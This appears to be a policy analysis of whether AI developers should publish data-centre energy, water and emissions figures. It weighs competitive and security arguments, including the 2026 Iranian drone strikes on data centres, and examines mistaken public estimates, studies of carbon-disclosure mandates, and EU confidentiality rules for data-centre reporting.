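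The bill would show how heavily Meta used the site, and a low load factor would reduce the limit. If the site spent the whole year on one training run, a rival could estimate the run's compute fairly closely, but developers rarely use a fleet that way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. Ownership doesn't always show who uses a site either, since SpaceX rents part of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

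### Microsoft's site figures

Cloud companies have long claimed that a site's power use is a trade secret whose release could harm their competitive position, according to *Microsoft Shares Data Center Campus Power and Water Usage* (Miller, 2026). In July 2026 Microsoft published power use figures for 29 locations. Miller, who reports on the data centre industry, couldn't remember any company doing so before. He describes the release as a response to residents' complaints about secrecy, which had become an obstacle to building. Microsoft had also recently stopped using non-disclosure agreements when developing sites.

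A table in Microsoft (2026) lists how much electricity and water the company's data centres used at each location in the year to June 2025. Boydton, Virginia, used the most electricity, at 3.11 million megawatt-hours, an average of 355 megawatts. At Microsoft's average PUE of 1.17, that could keep about 145,000 B200s running at full power, but the table doesn't show whether Boydton had any.

No competitive harm from the release had been publicly reported by early December 2026. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) reviewed the figures two months after they came out and didn't mention any. This is fairly weak evidence that such figures are harmless, since a competitor that had used them to plan its own construction would have no reason to announce it. Still, Microsoft had presumably weighed that risk and decided that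 its neighbours' hostility was the bigger problem.

Microsoft also limited what it disclosed. The table groups data centres by metropolitan area and covers only those Microsoft owns, which use about 43% of its electricity, not those it leases. The figures were already a year old when published, a long time in an industry where OpenAI triples its capacity every year. The table has no entry for Wisconsin, where Microsoft has been building an AI data centre called Fairwater, so rivals can learn more about that site from satellite images than from Microsoft's report.

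## Is there a security case for withholding?

Microsoft published its site figures in July 2026, four months after Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Operators of large data centres now have to think about attackers as well as competitors. An attacker could use data about individual sites to choose a target, and a rival state could use national totals to measure a country's AI capacity. Finely timed power readings could also reveal something about what a machine is doing, which is a good reason to keep live meter data private.

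Regulators, grid operators and policy researchers have made most of these security arguments. Companies have more often called a site's power use a trade secret. *Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026) reports that developers in the state use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to shield their deals. These methods hide a project from future neighbours and competing land buyers at least as well as from attackers.

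### Site data and attackers

In 2025, Texas lawmakers told the state's Public Utility Commission to survey data centres and cryptocurrency mines about their water and energy use. The commission sued the state attorney general's office in October 2026 to avoid releasing some of the answers. It wants to withhold each facility's county and regional water planning area, according to *PUC sues Paxton’s office over release of data center records* (Martinez and Goldenstein, 2026). The commission argues that these become sensitive when combined with the other answers, which cover electricity demand and consumption, water sources, cooling technology, and the utilities and infrastructure that serve the site. It says the details could help terrorists. KICKS 105's *Rural Texans Demand Transparency* reports that the commission is concerned about both physical attacks and cyberattacks.

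A Texas county covers about 1,000 square miles on average, so its name alone wouldn't lead anyone to a building. But if a rural county has only one large data centre, naming the county identifies the facility, and a reader can match it to a particular water source and power supply. An attacker might then learn about weak points that are hard to see from outside.

The security argument is serious, but the danger comes much more from infrastructure details than from the amount of electricity used. The commission could address most of that concern by releasing each facility's county and yearly consumption while withholding its water sources, cooling technology and connections. The commission's lawsuit instead targets the facts residents need to tell which facilities draw on their water and grid.

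The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, is more willing to publish. It wants to release data centres' electricity demand, water use and noise levels, but only six of more than 400 projects have agreed (Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*). ERCOT has its own rules for protecting sensitive grid information, including a stricter tier for the riskiest material, so it has almost certainly considered security. The low number of agreements shows that developers are reluctant, but not why.

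Others worry that attackers could reach the grid through a data centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, raised this risk in a comment to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission. IFP pointed out that data centres control gigawatts of power through networked software, so an attacker who compromised one could destabilise the grid. IFP later argued in *Speed for security bargain for AI data centers* that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made the risk more urgent.

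The proposed remedy is to give data centres faster grid connections if they meet security standards. Keeping last year's electricity total secret would not stop someone from breaking into a site's control systems. An attacker who wanted to cause the largest disturbance would look for the sites with the most capacity, and satellite images and permits already give a good idea of which sites those are.

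### The attacks in the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. AWS said a drone that landed nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). A Georgia Tech analysis describes this as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, though it is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site.

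The damage caused banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf to fail for more than 24 hours. In September, Amazon said it could not reactivate some of the sites, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers permanently lost data.

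There is no sign that Iran used published energy data to choose its targets. Amazon doesn't disclose how much electricity it consumes, so Iran can't have chosen the sites from Amazon's own figures. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests three motives: to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to damage or learn about military capabilities, and to disrupt daily life. Iran didn't need to know a building's electricity use for any of them. The researchers also think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. An attacker trying to weaken an army would gain more from a list of a data centre's customers, which cloud companies don't publish, than from figures on its electricity use.

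Attackers needed only a data centre's location, and large data centres are hard to hide. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that the cloud runs on physical sites that drones can hit. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. According to The Next Web (2026), the video opens with a blurred satellite view of the site, then cuts to sharp night-vision footage with the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Blurring the map had evidently not concealed the campus.

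Data centres are likely to remain targets. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a finding by the American think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies that Iran had expanded its target list to 29 technology facilities in four countries. Iran also claimed to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's media office called the claim fake news but confirmed a day later that authorities had responded to an incident, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* mentions reports that American or Israeli forces hit a data centre in Tehran in March.

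These cases involve states with drones and intelligence services. A lone saboteur has neither and would depend more on public records, so the Gulf attacks can't show that site data is harmless everywhere. An attacker who wanted to rank a list of 29 facilities by size would find the planned power that developers announce for their largest sites more useful than last year's consumption, especially for a site that is still growing.

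### What energy regulators already protect

American energy regulators have long had to separate dangerous details from ordinary facts. FERC began restricting some documents after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and issued its first full rules in 2003. It now calls the protected material critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), which FERC's *Electronic CEII Request Form* describes as "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about infrastructure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the information must also be potentially useful for planning an attack and do more than give a facility's general location. People with a legitimate need can get access if they sign a nondisclosure agreement.

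FERC tries to stop companies from using the CEII category to hide other information. Its *CEII Filing Guide* requires them to justify each request and to separate the public parts of a document from the protected parts.

Regulators have not placed data-centre load under critical electric infrastructure information (CEII) as a class. Critical electric infrastructure means important parts of the bulk-power system, broadly the transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. The Energy Department's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), excludes local distribution. A data centre is a customer of this system. An engineering study of its connection could qualify for protection because it might reveal weaknesses in the network, but a yearly total in megawatt-hours contains no engineering detail. CEII also covers only information that federal agencies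 produce or receive, so it doesn't prevent a developer from publishing its own electricity use.

In June 2026, six grid operators and a group of utilities asked FERC to tighten the rules for sharing sensitive infrastructure information, known as CEII (ISO New England, *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information*, 2026). They expect data-centre growth to bring more requests for CEII. New York's operator already handles between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year. However, they saw no need to change the definition of CEII and didn't ask FERC to add data centres' electricity use to it.

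The petition contains support for both sides of the argument about combining data. Like the Texas commission, the operators warn that disclosures that look harmless individually may become dangerous together, particularly as AI improves the analysis. But they also ask FERC whether information should lose its protection early once someone has sufficiently aggregated it or removed identifying details, which implies that a total can be safe to release even when the data behind it isn't.

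One example of material that raises security concerns is the transmission data and model files exposed in 2022, when hackers broke into Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that works on power projects. Engineers use such files to simulate how a network behaves, so a saboteur could learn from them which failures would do the most damage. A list of customers' yearly consumption would be much less useful for that purpose.

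The operators also complain that companies have an incentive to label information "confidential" when they should perhaps request CEII status, because the "confidential" label gives similar protection with less risk of penalties. A company's choice of label is therefore weak evidence of whether it fears attackers or competitors.

FERC's rules for data centres may still change what information regulators hold. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC orders new reliability standards for data centers and other computational loads* (2026) describes an order requiring the body that writes American grid standards to decide which data centres must register and comply. The order concerns grid stability, not confidentiality, but if registered data centres have to hand over more engineering information, some of it could qualify as CEII.

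### National totals and rival states

Neither the Texas commission nor the grid operators argue that national totals would help a foreign government. The strongest argument that they would is that electricity limits how many chips a country can run, so a rival state could follow the total from year to year and adjust its own investment. It might also compare the total with the sites it knew about and discover that it had missed a large one.

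The American government doesn't treat the total electricity use of the country's data centres as a secret. According to Energy Department figures that Willkie Farr & Gallagher cite, they used 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, and are projected to use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, proposed a yearly survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, to replace estimates with data from each facility, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency could then publish national totals without releasing every site's answers.

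The total electricity use of all data centres is also a crude measure of AI capacity. Suppose a rival knew that American data centres had used exactly 450 TWh in a year, an average of about 51 gigawatts. If AI's share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and the chips could be anything from H100s to B200s, the highest estimate of AI computing power would be about 3.5 times the lowest. Data on chip sales would narrow that range more than a better electricity figure would.

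Finding a hidden site would be harder still. A 1-gigawatt site with an average load of 70% uses about 6 TWh a year, about a fifth of the uncertainty in Guidi and colleagues' estimate for the largest American data centres. The method would work better in a country with only one or two large AI sites, where the national total is nearly the same as the total for a single site.

### Detail and delay

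The risk depends on how much detail a figure contains and how old it is when it comes out:

| Figure | What an attacker or hostile state could gain | Would delay reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Company total for a year | Almost nothing about any one site | There is little risk to reduce |
| National total for a year | A rough trend in all computing, including AI | Somewhat, while capacity is growing quickly |
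| Site total for a year | How heavily the owner used a site, which is usually one with a public location | Yes, while the site is growing |
| Engineering details of a site's power and cooling | Possible weak points | Very little, because the equipment stays in place for years |
| Live meter reading | Information about current activity | Yes, especially if the operator also averages the readings |

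The security case for withholding is strongest for engineering details and live readings, and it would hold even if the operator had no competitors. The public doesn't need these to judge a developer's emissions. The case is also good for military sites and sites whose existence is secret.

Security adds a little to the commercial case for withholding an ordinary site's yearly total, and almost nothing to the case for withholding a company total. It gives a site's operator a reason to leave out infrastructure details and perhaps to group neighbouring buildings, as Microsoft did by reporting metropolitan areas, but only a weak reason to withhold the electricity figure altogether.

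Security concerns add little to the case for withholding environmental figures for a training run or a prompt. These figures don't have to identify a site, and a hostile government would learn no more from them than a competing developer would.

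## What is lost when the figures are withheld?

Grid planners, towns near data centres, business customers, investors and researchers all make decisions that depend on AI companies' energy and emissions figures. When companies withhold those figures, these groups rely on estimates, and some widely used estimates have been badly wrong.

### Who needs the figures

The groups need different things:

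| Who | What they want to know | Figure they need |
|---|---|---|
| Grid planners | How much power a site will draw, and when | Expected and actual load at each site |
| Host communities | What a site does to local water, air and electricity bills | Yearly electricity, water use and on-site generation |
| Corporate customers | How much their own use of AI emits | Energy and emissions per token for the model they use |
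| Investors | How exposed a developer is to energy costs, regulation and local opposition | Company totals that include rented computers |
| Researchers and policymakers | How fast AI's footprint is growing | AI's share of company totals, and training energy with the method used |

Grid planners have to commit to power lines and power stations years before a data centre reaches full load. Oviedo and colleagues argue that training, rapid adoption and the concentration of capacity in a few places strain the grid more than answering requests does. Per-prompt figures are therefore of little help to planners. Forecasts made without good data have been badly wrong before. In 1999 one forecaster warned that the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010, but data centres' share peaked at around 2%. If planners build for demand that never arrives, other customers may have to pay for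 the unused equipment.

Planners' needs alone don't justify publication, because a developer can give them its expected load in confidence. Residents usually can't get the figures that way. They have to decide whether to support or oppose a project, often before it is built, and a utility's confidential forecast doesn't help them.

Many corporate customers have promised to reach net zero, and the AI services they buy count towards their Scope 3 emissions. Luccioni and colleagues warn that unmeasured emissions from AI undermine those promises, and advise customers to demand environmental data in their contracts. These emissions are usually small. For the company described earlier that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, the estimates ran from 3.7 to 13.4 tonnes, equivalent to three to eleven passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back. But a customer with only those estimates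 can't tell whether switching models would cut its emissions, so an efficient developer can't win its business by offering lower emissions.

Investors could use company totals to judge which developers a carbon price or a gas shortage would hurt most. The fall in sustainable funds suggests that most investors have stopped asking for these totals, though some Amazon shareholders are still pressing the company about the environmental impact of its data centres and the opposition to them.

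### The United Nations' call for disclosure

In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that communities are "often left in the dark" about the infrastructure going up around them (Guterres, 2026, *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week*). He proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, under which every major AI company would measure and publish its carbon, water and land footprints. He also asked the companies to commit to running every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

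UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) says that the figures should be comparable across companies. Guterres didn't specify whether companies should report by year, site or model, a choice that would greatly affect how much rivals could learn. A yearly total for Google would reveal very little about Gemini. The initiative also can't compel anyone to take part.

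Governments had a chance to go further at COP31, the UN climate conference that Türkiye hosted in November. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* invites countries and companies to power AI with cleaner energy and to support reporting of its impacts. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), announced that signatories were committing to "measurable actions". But under its own terms, the pledge's objectives are voluntary and it creates no new obligations. Asking AI providers for energy and environmental data is one of the optional commitments in an annex, so a country can sign the pledge without agreeing to do it. For these reasons, the criticism in the title of World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) is fair.

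The pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, but only nine were from countries, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign. Amazon declined to comment, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia didn't reply to questions. Fear of competitors doesn't explain their absence well, because signing wouldn't have obliged them to reveal anything. Politics may explain it better, since President Trump has withdrawn the United States from the UN climate process.

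### Three watt-hours per query

For about two years, the best-known number in this debate was 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query, or ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 interview with John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hennessy told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. He was talking about financial cost, not electricity, and had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers.

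That October, Alex de Vries-Gao, then publishing as Alex de Vries, used the remark to estimate that each exchange consumed about 3 watt-hours. He also relied on a Google blog post from 2009, when search engines worked very differently, that put the average search at 0.3 watt-hours.

To see how far the number had spread, the researchers examined 100 news articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption", all published by 11 April 2025. Of these, 53 contained the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison. Another 22 contained a different precise number for ChatGPT, probably often calculated from the same source. Only five included a call for transparency or caution about the figures.

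Two months later, Sam Altman gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours, about a ninth of the older 3 watt-hour estimate. That estimate may have been right when de Vries-Gao published it, though. Google's median Gemini prompt apparently used about 8 watt-hours as late as May 2024. OpenAI has never published a figure for 2023, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimate was wrong from the start or had become outdated, which regular publication would have shown.

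### The training run that emitted "as much as five cars"

In 2019, Emma Strubell and two co-authors estimated the emissions of a neural architecture search at Google, in which software tries out many model designs to find a better one. Their estimate was 284 tonnes, about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, including fuel. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Most of them worked at Google and had access to its records.

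The largest part of the error came from overestimating the amount of computing. Google's researchers had tested designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best. Their paper didn't make this obvious, so Strubell's team assumed full-size tests, which made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The team also had to assume general-purpose graphics chips in an average American data centre, because Google hadn't published the energy use of its own systems. This inflated the estimate by a further factor of almost five. The grid that powered the search was about as carbon-intensive as the American average, so nearly all of that factor came from Google's more efficient chips and buildings.

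The mistake grew as others repeated it. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), the Google team found that more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 study for AI's emissions. Some confused the search, which Google ran once, with training the model that the search produced. Training that model emitted 2.4 kilograms, so those papers overstated its emissions by a factor of about 120,000.

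Strubell later wrote the survey of 754 models with Luccioni. In it, they reply that the 2019 paper was for specialists who would have understood what the estimate covered, and that the confusion began when a tweet about it spread to the press. They also point out that the "five cars" estimate is now too low for large models. Training Meta's Llama 3 family emitted about 40 times that amount.

Google could have prevented the episode by publishing how much energy the search used, which was 7.5 megawatt-hours. Competitors would have gained almost nothing from that figure, since Google released the winning design for anyone to use.

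OpenAI also shared more at the time. It gave Patterson and colleagues measurements from GPT-3's training, including the chips' average power, the speed they achieved and the total compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. They used these to calculate that training took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes. So OpenAI gave researchers at a rival company better information than they could have worked out from an emissions figure. Its silence about GPT-4 two years later fits the idea that commercial competition changed its attitude.

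### Benchmarks that overstate energy use

Independent researchers can measure open models themselves, but they rarely batch requests as heavily as a large company would. Oviedo and colleagues compared their estimates for busy servers with widely cited figures that left out batching. After adjusting for number formats, they found overestimates of 4 to 20 times:

| Model | Source of the higher figure | Higher figure (Wh per query) | Oviedo and colleagues' median (Wh per query) | Ratio |
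|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | International Energy Agency | 2.25 | 0.63 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AI Energy Score | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | International Energy Agency | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |

The International Energy Agency advises governments, so errors of this size can reach the people who write energy policy. Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov created the AI Energy Score benchmark to encourage transparency. The figure of 3.4 watt-hours per query for Command-R Plus, the highest in their survey, comes from the same benchmark and may overstate commercial energy use by a similar factor.

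The comparison's authors all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low numbers, and their own figures are also estimates. However, two sets of measurements on well-loaded servers gave 0.04 and 0.05 watt-hours for Llama 3.1 70B, lower than the team's 0.09, though most such measurements cover only the chips. Agreement with the companies' disclosures is weaker support. Altman's figure and Google's both fall within the middle half of the team's estimates for large models, but that range is wide, from 0.16 to 0.60 watt-hours, so they were likely to fall within it.

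If outsiders tend to guess too high, developers could improve their reputations by publishing accurate figures. Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University research behind the transparency initiative, called it "a golden chance" for the industry to correct wrong perceptions. Luccioni and colleagues think that exaggerated estimates have instead made developers even less willing to publish, because the estimates make them look bad.

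The argument is stronger for some figures than for others. Google and Altman chose to release energy per prompt, which turned out to be lower than most people thought. A company's total may be no lower than outsiders expect, so its managers have less reason to release it quickly. If ClientEarth's estimate of more than 127 million tons for OpenAI is too high, OpenAI could best rebut it by publishing its own projections.

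Missing data can also make AI look better than it is. Luccioni and colleagues examined the common claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10%, which comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group. The consultancy based the estimate on its experience with clients and didn't publish a detailed calculation. It repeated the number in a 2023 report that Google commissioned, and researchers and journalists later cited it.

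The Google team's 2022 forecast that training emissions would level off and then shrink is also hard to check. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has since produced about 16 times the emissions of training GPT-3, but one large model doesn't refute a forecast about the whole field. The team calculated retrospectively that AI had used 10–15% of Google's electricity during one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Outsiders would need the same measurement for later years to test the forecast. The retrospective calculation also weakens any claim that separating AI from the rest of Google's business is too difficult.

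### Does mandatory reporting reduce emissions?

Better information might make newspaper coverage more accurate without changing what companies do. Economists have tested whether disclosure changes companies' behavior by studying older industries, where governments have required emissions reports for years.

From 2013, British companies listed on major stock exchanges had to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) studied how this affected emissions from sites such as power plants and steel mills. They compared how emissions changed at these companies' sites and at sites owned by listed companies elsewhere in Europe, over a ten-year period around the new rule. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a European recession,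 would therefore cancel out. They took emissions data from the EU carbon market's verified records instead of the companies' own reports.

Emissions from the British-owned sites fell by about 8% relative to the others. This is surprisingly large given that the figures for each site were already in a public register. The new law mainly required companies to add them up and put the total where investors and journalists would see it. The researchers call this a "pillory" effect. The result suggests that official figures for AI could matter even where satellite images and permits already allow good estimates. But companies with many sites, foreign operations or several lines of business cut their emissions less, and the largest AI companies have all three.

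*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found a larger fall in emissions after the same law, about 16%, which companies achieved through costly changes to their operations. The study relied on voluntary reports and commercial estimates, so the 8% figure is probably more reliable for the sites it covers. Neither study can completely separate the effect of the emissions rule from that of the law's other reporting duties, such as those on diversity and human rights.

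Downar and colleagues found no significant change in gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, after the rule took effect. They mention a study of Chinese companies that did find lower returns, along with less local pollution, after social and environmental reporting became mandatory. The British result is weak evidence about whether reporting exposes trade secrets, because rivals could already look up the figures for each site, and a steel mill's emissions reveal much less about its technology than a training run's energy use does.

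### When rivals learn from each other

The American evidence is more directly relevant to competition. Since 2010, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required thousands of industrial facilities to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which published the data. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data was published. Measuring emissions and reporting them privately to the regulator had no significant effect.

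Tomar attributes the cuts to benchmarking. Managers compared their facility with similar ones, found they were doing badly and improved. They seem to have improved partly because they expected stricter laws.

In Tomar's study, the public benefit came from companies learning from their rivals, which is what AI developers fear. If OpenAI saw Google's energy figures and found a similar saving, Google would lose part of its lead, but the industry would use less electricity for the same work. A developer's loss is therefore not necessarily a loss to society. It would be one if companies then spent less on efficiency because they could no longer keep the advantage, but these studies don't measure whether that happens.

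Companies can also move emissions to where nobody has to report them. The American rule applied to facilities that emitted more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants covered by the rule cut their emission rates by 7%, but that companies' overall emissions did not fall. Companies that owned plants both above and below the threshold appear to have shifted emissions to those below it. If a rule covered only the data centres an AI developer owns, the developer could similarly move work to rented ones. Microsoft's site table already leaves out leased data centres.

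### Reasons for doubt

The effect on AI could be smaller than these studies suggest. Steel companies may have had cheap savings they had never looked for, whereas AI developers already have strong reasons to save energy. Patterson and colleagues note that across four generations of Google's TPUs, a chip's power rating rose almost exactly in line with the total cost of owning it. Publication might affect where developers get their electricity more than how much they use, because a developer in a hurry can find gas more convenient than wind. Even an 8% cut would be small compared with the industry's growth. Meta's emissions rose 45% in 2025, and growth at that rate would cancel the cut in less than three months.

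American companies may also feel less pressure than they did in Tomar's study. Trump supports rapid AI expansion and fossil fuels, so managers have less reason to expect strict climate laws. In a post for Columbia Law School's blog, Tomar (2023) cautions that a rule aimed at investors might work differently from the one he studied. It would depend on investors caring about the figures, and most currently show little interest.

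Energy figures per prompt can mislead even when they are accurate. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours for an ordinary query to a large model, but 3.91 for the long answers that reasoning models give. A billion ordinary queries a day would use about 0.7 gigawatt-hours, but the total would rise to 1.7 if one in ten required a long answer. A developer could truthfully publish the ordinary figure while most of its electricity went to long answers. Better efficiency can also lead people to use AI more, so energy per prompt may fall while the total rises. The researchers recommend publishing ranges that reflect different kinds of use instead of a single average.

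Some people feel that critics single AI out. Training GPT-3 produced about the same emissions as three return flights of a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Bitcoin used an estimated 78 to 121 terawatt-hours in 2021, at least five times what all of Google used in 2020. These comparisons are fair for 2021, but the largest training runs and the companies' totals are much larger now.

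Luccioni and colleagues cite ingredient labels on food and published side effects of medicines as proof that transparency and competition can coexist. But an ingredient list doesn't give the quantities in a recipe, whereas a rival could estimate a model's size fairly well from its energy per token on named chips. The British emissions rule is a closer parallel. If OpenAI or Anthropic had to report a yearly total, including emissions from rented computers, they would have to do little more than Britain's listed steel and power companies have done since 2013. Reporting a figure for each model would require considerably more of them, and the customers trying to count their own emissions have the best claim to that figure.

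## How does European law treat the secrecy claim?

European regulators collect yearly electricity and water figures for individual data centres and can demand to know how much energy a developer used to train a model, but they do not make either public. The European Union (EU) defends this as protection of commercial secrets, though its own laws on environmental information limit that defence.

### Emissions and commercial secrets

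The EU is a party to the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives people a right to environmental information held by public authorities. An authority may refuse a request to protect a company's commercial confidentiality, but it must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. It may not use the exception to withhold information about emissions into the environment.

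EU Directive 2003/4 requires national authorities to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in disclosure in every case. They may not use commercial confidentiality to refuse a request for information on emissions. Regulation 1367/2006 covers EU institutions such as the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under that regulation, an overriding public interest in disclosure automatically exists when the information relates to emissions.

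The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted "emissions" broadly in its 2016 *Bayer CropScience* ruling (case C-442/14). A Dutch bee protection foundation had asked the national pesticide regulator for documents about products containing the insecticide imidacloprid, and Bayer had objected. The Court held that emissions include any release that happens or is foreseeable under realistic conditions of use, such as spraying a pesticide on a field, and not only releases from factories. Information on emissions covers their nature, composition, quantity, date and place. It also covers data that lets the public check whether the regulator assessed the emissions correctly, and studies of their longer-term effects.

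On the same day, in a case about the weedkiller glyphosate, the Court held that information doesn't qualify as emissions information just because it has some link to emissions, even a direct one. Otherwise nearly all environmental information would qualify, and the commercial exception would protect almost nothing.

Electricity use is clearly environmental information, because the directive's definition includes energy that is likely to affect the air, water or land. It is much less clear whether it is also information on emissions, and *Bayer CropScience* doesn't settle the question. A data centre's electricity use implies a certain amount of carbon dioxide, but power stations release it, often far away. A company could reasonably argue that its electricity figures are only linked to emissions and are not information on them.

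Requesters have a better case when the operator burns fuel on site, as with backup generators or the gas turbines that some AI data centres use. They could also argue that the EU's industrial pollution law counts heat as an emission, and that a site's electricity use approximates the heat its chips release. A court might not accept this argument, because the Court in *Bayer CropScience* refused to take its definition of emissions from industrial pollution law.

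The public would have a much stronger claim to emissions figures in tonnes than to the megawatt-hours used to calculate them. But neither of the EU's two main reporting schemes for AI's energy use collects emissions figures.

### The data-centre database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centres to report on their energy performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, which apply to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. That is enough for about 240 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, so the rules cover any sizeable AI data centre. Operators had to send their first reports by September 2024, and since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May each year.

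The operator does the reporting, so a developer that rents all its computers has nothing to file. An operator that needs data from its customers may collect it anonymously. Even a reader with access to the whole database couldn't look up OpenAI's share of a Microsoft site.

Operators report 24 indicators for each site. The main ones differ a lot in their legal status and in their value to a competitor:

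| Figure | Is it information on emissions? | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and computers' energy | Doubtful, since most of the carbon dioxide comes from power stations | How efficient the site's cooling and power systems are |
| Energy from backup generators | Probably, because the fuel burns on site | Almost nothing |
| Waste heat reused | Arguably, since the remaining heat escapes | Very little |
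| Water taken in | Probably not, because it is a withdrawal and not a release | Something about the cooling design |
| Installed computing power in kilowatts | No | A rough number of chips |
| Server capacity | No | Little about AI, because the measure rates general-purpose processors |

Installed power and the energy the computers used are the most revealing combination, because a competitor could calculate the site's load factor from them instead of guessing it.

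The Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. It gives averages for a type or size of data centre only when the group has at least three sites. The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so a 1-gigawatt AI campus is grouped with sites a hundredth of its size. National totals have no minimum number of sites. In a country with only two reporting data centres, each operator could subtract its own figures from the total to find its competitor's, but residents could not.

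Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all figures for individual sites confidential and to treat them as information affecting operators' commercial interests. It cites the commercial exceptions in two EU laws on access to information, including Article 4(2)(d) of Directive 2003/4.

In the regulation's introduction, the Commission notes that the directive protects trade secrets and that the public version of the database must contain aggregated data. It then concludes that all the reported figures must stay confidential. This doesn't follow, because the first rule protects only information that is secret under some other law, and the second determines what appears on a website, not what an authority may release on request.

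The clause also seems inconsistent with the publication rules in the Energy Efficiency Directive, under which governments must require operators to publish much of this information themselves, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. An authority may therefore have to withhold a figure that the operator should already have made public.

### How the clause got into the regulation

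The Commission's first draft of the regulation, from December 2023, provided for publishing the data in aggregated form. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each responded in early 2024 by proposing the same new article. It would classify all information about individual data centres as confidential, which would also block freedom of information requests. The final version, adopted in March 2024, included the article almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares Microsoft's proposal with the regulation and finds that the Commission also copied the explanation in the introduction.

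The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is true of the public database, which was always going to show only aggregated data. But the draft had no comparable provision for refusing requests, the part that matters most to a journalist or a resident. An unnamed EU official added that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and had adopted a text reflecting them, "as per usual practice".

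Microsoft said it supported greater transparency and was taking further steps towards it "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope didn't respond. Three months later Microsoft published its own location figures. Although they cover metropolitan areas rather than individual sites, they are hard to reconcile with a rule that treats every such figure as commercially harmful.

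According to sources close to the Commission, officials feared that operators would stop reporting if the Commission published their figures. Confidentiality had not persuaded most operators to obey the law, though publication might have reduced reporting further. Only about 770 data centres, or 36% of those eligible, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable.

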